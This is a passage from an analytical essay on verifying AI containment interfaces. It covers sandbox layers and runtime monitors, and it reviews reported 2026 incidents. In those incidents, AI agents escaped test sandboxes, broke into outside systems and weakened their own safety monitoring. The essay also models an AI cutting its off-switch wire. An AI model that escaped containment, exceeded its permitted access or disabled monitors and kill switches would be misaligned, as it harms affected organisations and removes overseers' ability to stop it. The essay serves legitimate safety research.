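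The usual reply is to add more layers. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, so an AI that gets around one still faces the other. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious plan, in which engineers build everything out of simple hardware parts that have their own proofs and reveal any tampering.

Moon and Varshney also argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI improves, because it depends on whether the running software matches the specification, not on how capable the AI is. This holds only if the match is perfect. If it isn't, a more capable AI is more likely to find the gap, and a flaw that did no harm for ten years because nobody knew about it could become an extra move as soon as an AI discovers it. On this point, the argument for layers is stronger than the argument from proof.

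### People who read the output

An AI can also act through the people who read what it writes. Metere accepts that his methods don't prevent an AI from revealing secrets in an ordinary message, or from persuading an operator to approve a request they should refuse. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation to other methods. ElBendary (2026) describes the same limit in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*. An ordinary program can reliably check whether a request has the right form and went through the right steps, but not whether its content is harmful.

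One reply is to narrow this channel as well. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a program that checks mathematical proofs, and can only add to a library of proved facts. It would have little opportunity to persuade anybody, but it would be useless for most of what people want from AI.

Metere tries to measure how much information a channel can carry. If the software accepts requests for ten kinds of permission and refuses everything else, there are 11 possible results, so he concludes that each request can reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 11, or about 3.5, bits of information. But this counts only the *kind* of request. A request to open a web page also contains an address, which could include an entire password. A valid limit would have to count everything that leaves the machine.

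Even a very small channel can matter if people rely on it. Suppose the AI can answer only "yes" or "no", and the guard asks whether it is safe to reconnect the cable. A false "yes" could lead the guard to reconnect it when it is unsafe. The harm an answer can do depends on the question and on what the guard can do next, and the interface controls neither.

The designers could instead keep the people who read the AI's output away from the switch. The guard would never see anything the AI wrote, and the readers would have no key to the room. This replaces a question about psychology with one about physical access, as long as no reader calls the guard.

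## Do interfaces hold, do guarantees stay useful, and are departures noticed in time?

Even a perfect proof about an interface doesn't show whether the AI's effects stay inside it, whether a confined AI is still useful, or whether people would notice an escape in time to respond. These are empirical questions, and several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence.

### The incidents of 2026

In the best-documented incidents, AI agents were taking tests of their hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in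 which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic believed to be offline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one evaluation. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that a model OpenAI was training gained limited internet access on 20 September despite its network isolation.

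AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its runs. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. It is hard to get a general rate from these numbers because AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a single hard evaluation, whereas Anthropic searched a much larger collection of runs for any in which a model had reached the internet.

Even AISI's own runs are hard to compare. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the difference between the models may be partly due to which agent happened to start first.

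### A wrong model or an incomprehensible AI?

In Anthropic's case, the test environment had an open path to the internet that neither Anthropic nor the partner running the tests knew about. The models then used basic techniques. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than to a failure of alignment. A proof that assumed no internet access would have been vacuous, and even an AI that wasn't especially capable could have made it so.

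In the AISI incident, by contrast, the agents stayed within the interface, using internet access that AISI had deliberately granted so that they could download tools. AISI had expected them not to use this access against real people, which is an assumption about what an AI chooses to do rather than what it can do. AISI says that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved. A model of the interface with the single move "download a tool" would have been wrong from the start, because the same connection also let the agents write to strangers.

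The July incident at OpenAI comes closest to an AI outwitting its designers. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws in it that nobody knew about. People could still work out afterwards what had happened. OpenAI published a detailed reconstruction, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a separate inquiry, for which the three spent six days at OpenAI. Nothing in these reports looks like the work of a strongly uncontainable AI, whose successful strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful.

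However, incident reports leave out anything an AI did that nobody could recognise as a success. The reported incidents show that ordinary mistakes about the environment are enough to defeat an interface, but they are weak evidence about whether stranger failures also occur.

None of these reports describes a formally verified interface, so the incidents don't count against the kind of proof that Moon and Varshney gave for PocketFlow. They do bear on effect exclusivity, which such a proof has to assume. In July, the agents escaped through a service that the sandbox deliberately offered them. If OpenAI had proved that the agents could contact only this service, the proof could have been correct and the agents would still have escaped, because it wouldn't have covered what the service could do for them.

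A direct test would put a capable agent behind a verified interface and have separate equipment record everything that leaves the machine. Investigators would match each outside effect with an entry in the interface's log. One effect without an entry would refute effect exclusivity for that installation. If engineers could explain how the agent produced that effect, their model was wrong in a way they might have discovered. If they had complete records and still couldn't explain it, that would be evidence that the AI was using something we don't understand. A test with no unexplained effects would be weaker evidence, since the equipment might be measuring the wrong things.

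### What a narrow interface costs

AISI and OpenAI had reasons for leaving these interfaces wide. AISI wanted its agents to have the tools for their task and to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that its controls "balanced security and utility", because some work needed web browsing or software packages. To weigh these reasons, we would need to know how many fewer tasks AISI's agents would have solved with less access, but AISI's report doesn't give this number.

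Some evidence suggests that restrictions on agents can be only a modest burden. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it evidently found evaluations under such controls worth running. According to IT之家, OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models no longer train with a live internet connection. Odersky and colleagues had agents write programs in a restricted form of Scala and reported no significant loss in performance.

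A finding of "no significant loss" can miss a loss that matters. Suppose an agent solves 80 per cent of 400 tasks with unrestricted tools and 75 per cent of another 400 with restricted ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real loss of 5 points. Giving both versions of the agent the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise.

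Tightening an interface late is expensive and delays research. OpenAI says that its changes after July came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and IT之家 reports that the September incident stopped the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models for 11 days. Both accounts include rebuilding systems already in use, so they probably overstate the expense and delay of starting with a narrow interface.

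A narrow interface can also make a task impossible, which affects safety as well as usefulness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the July incident. These were 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel during the incident. In May, during training, an agent had tried to get internet access because its task depended on files that it couldn't reach. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended scope, although agents also exceeded it in some runs with correct instructions.

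So if designers remove a tool but keep a task that needs it, they may give the agent a reason to look for a way around the interface. They could remove such tasks too, or make it acceptable for the agent to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI also reports that restoring some of the usual safeguards, the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test by a factor of more than 100. The post doesn't give the corresponding change in the number of tasks they solved. An experiment could settle the question by running the same agent on the same tasks with the wide and the narrow interface, and reporting successes, time taken and requests for human help alongside any attempts to get out. It should also separate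 the tasks that the narrow interface makes impossible from those it only slows down, because only the impossible tasks put a hard limit on what the confined agent can be used for.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

People can try to detect when an interface fails. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed for machines such as cars and robots, checks during operation whether a system is still behaving as its verified model allows. An engineer first proves that the model is safe. ModelPlex then derives a test from the model, which passes if the model allows the system to move from one set of measurements to the next. As long as every test passes, the safety proof covers what has happened so far. If a test fails, the proof no longer applies and a fallback, such as braking, takes over. A related test checks the controller's decisions before the machine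 carries them out.

The two tests detect different ways an AI could depart from its model. Before a request takes effect, software can check it against the list of moves and block it if it isn't listed. But if a permitted request has an effect the model doesn't predict, or an effect occurs without any request, a test on measurements can detect this only afterwards.

The fallback must still work at that point. A car that departs from its model can usually brake, provided it has kept enough distance. For an AI, the obvious fallback is the off switch, but the failed test may have been the first sign that the switch doesn't work. A fallback for an AI therefore shouldn't rely on the part of the model that has just turned out to be wrong, as a second switch on the same wire would.

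The tests also cannot detect changes in anything that nobody measures. In the switch example, if the monitor records only whether the AI is running and the AI cuts the wire while the humans wait, the monitor records a running AI before and after the cut, as the model predicts. The mismatch appears only when somebody presses the button and nothing happens. A small test current through the wire would reveal the cut at once, but somebody has to think of measuring it, and the AI must be unable to fake the reading. If the AI has copied itself to another machine, every measurement of the original machine may still look normal.

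*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in models that an AI learns from data. Such a model may predict the same reward for two histories that differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. The model may then be good enough for the task but leave out information that safety depends on.

### Models that learn from the agent

ModelPlex needs a verified model, and nobody has one for a language-model agent. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes building the model while the agent runs. Developers define a set of states and actions by hand. The software then records the agent's steps, estimates the probability of each transition from how often it has occurred, and passes the resulting Markov decision process to a model checker. In Koohestani's example of an agent that repairs faulty programs, the checker might calculate the probability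 of success or the expected number of further steps, and raise an alarm if either crosses a threshold.

This is useful for noticing that an agent is stuck in a loop but, as Koohestani acknowledges, checking a running system can't prove anything about paths that nobody has observed. If the AI has worked or idled in each of 1,000 steps, the learned model gives cutting the wire a probability of zero. When the AI cuts it, if the developers have defined a state for this, the software adds the new transition to the model. An alarm then depends on whether somebody set a threshold that this transition affects.

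Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an agent's model record how far it should be trusted. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mainly in one corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never seen may use the same route. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified. If the robot's safety margin shrinks elsewhere, the verifier could reject risky changes to its behaviour or have it collect more data.

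For our purposes this improves on Koohestani's design, because it treats a route without data as unknown rather than as something that never happens, much like the third truth value in the may and must models. But it is a research agenda rather than a tested system, and it can mark only routes that the model can represent. Delgrange also wants the verifier to develop together with the agent instead of remaining an external auditor. That makes sense for a robot trying to avoid forklifts, but it is worrying if the check is meant to catch an AI that might act against its operators.

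OpenAI relies on a third method, in which software scans the reasoning that a model writes down while it works for signs of misconduct. This requires no formal model of the environment, so it might catch a move that no modeller has listed, but it doesn't prove anything. The AI must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that agents weakened some of its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

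### When a warning comes too late

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. In the switch example this is the state *locked*, and a warning is useful only if the humans can act on it before that state is reached.

Suppose that cutting the wire takes the AI n steps, and that pressing the button works until the end of step n. If the AI starts in step 1, the humans can see the damage at the beginning of step 2 at the earliest. If the report takes d steps to reach them and they take r steps to decide, they press in step 2 + d + r. Detection therefore helps only if

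2 + d + r ≤ n

In the earlier version of the slow cut, n was 1, so even an instant report came too late. If n is 10, the humans can spend up to eight steps on reporting and deciding. They could also prevent *locked* without a monitor by pressing the button in step 1, but then they would have no AI. A timely warning lets them leave the AI on and still be sure of turning it off.

The condition has to hold for the fastest way of disabling the switch, even if nobody has listed that way. Monitoring therefore requires a bound on the AI's speed instead of a complete list of its moves. Such a bound may be easier to justify, for example if the AI would have to get a robot across a locked building. But it is hard to see how to establish one when everything happens inside a computer network.

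In 2026 people often noticed late:

| Who ran the tests | First action against outside systems or people in the incident | When they noticed | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | an alert from general security monitoring |
| OpenAI | 9 July (a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform) | 19 July | a security alert about activity on its own systems |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | a review of old test records |

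AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert, so nearly all of its delay came before anyone knew there was a problem. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had announced its own incident, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Outsiders sometimes find what developers haven't disclosed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding public websites where AI agents had gathered.

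An alert doesn't help if people misjudge it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity and responders traced it to the evaluation, but according to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In the inequality, d is small here but r is very large.

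OpenAI has since tried to shorten both. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a real counterpart of the off switch that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the model can produce no further output for that job. The control is outside the jobs' own code, and if Control Room fails, every request for output is refused.

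With both measures, at most about 31 minutes should pass between a severe alert and a stop. That would have been quick enough in July if the alert had come in time. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is a poor guide to how early the monitor would detect a different one.

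Control Room's *off* is also narrow. It stops the model's output, but a program an agent has already started on another machine could keep running. Because agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, a guarantee would also require some reason to believe that they can't reach the switch itself.

Developers could measure all these delays with drills. Someone outside the monitoring team would stage different kinds of harmless departures without warning and record when the alert came, when people decided to act and when the AI stopped. The slowest response would matter more than the average, because the guarantee has to hold every time. Developers would still need to estimate n separately, and the drills would test only the kinds of departure someone had thought to stage.

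### Adding a move after somebody has seen it

Suppose the operators find the wire cut and the AI still running, and want to add this move to their model. A move has to specify the next state for each human choice, but the operators have seen only what happened when nobody pressed the button. Of the nine possible responses in the earlier table, three fit the observation, because they lead to *locked* if the humans wait. The three differ in whether pressing the button would have led to *off*, *run* or *locked*.

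A cautious modeller adds all three as may moves. The standing guarantee is now known to be false of this system, because the operators have found the AI running with a switch that doesn't work. But whether [H]off holds in *run* is still unknown, since pressing the switch might work while the AI is cutting the wire. An engineer could settle this by examining the wiring or testing a copy of the switch. If the wire turns out to have broken by itself, the modeller would give the move to the environment instead of the AI, which makes no difference to [H]off.

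Some earlier results don't need to be checked again. Extra moves never weaken the AI or help the humans, so proofs that the AI can save its work, or that one operator can't restart it alone, still hold.

For the humans' own guarantees, the modeller can keep the old strategy and check only how it fares against the new moves. The check depends on the goal:

- If the humans want to stay out of trouble for ever, take the set of states that the old strategy could lead to. The strategy still works if every new move, combined with the strategy's choice in that state, leads back into this set.
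- If the humans want to reach *off* eventually, number the states by the round in which the Pre calculation added them, so that *off* has 0 and the states from which the humans can force it in one step have 1. The strategy still works if every new move leads to a state with a lower number than the one before.

If the AI is running on a battery after the humans have cut the mains, a new program that drains the battery faster passes the second check, because it brings the AI closer to *off*. A newly discovered way to recharge the battery fails the check, but that doesn't yet refute the guarantee, since the humans may have another strategy, such as removing the charger. The modeller can find out whether they do by rerunning the Pre calculation on the extended model.

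Delgrange suggests automating this kind of revision. When the delivery robot meets a blocked corridor, a language model would propose a new description of the warehouse, and a verifier would check it against the specification and report any counterexamples. This could save a lot of work, but the verifier can show only that the description meets the specification, so somebody still has to compare it with the real warehouse.

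Adding only the observed move to the model is also risky. After finding that agents had compromised one of its internal services, OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its tests on 7 July 2026. The agents had internet access again on 8 July, through a different flaw in the same service. In the switch example, an AI that has cut the wire has shown that it can reach the wire. It might also be able to bridge the wire, so that pressing the button does nothing, or to wait and cut it at a worse moment. The modeller should therefore allow every move that access to the wire makes possible, and remove one only after finding a physical reason why the AI can't make it.
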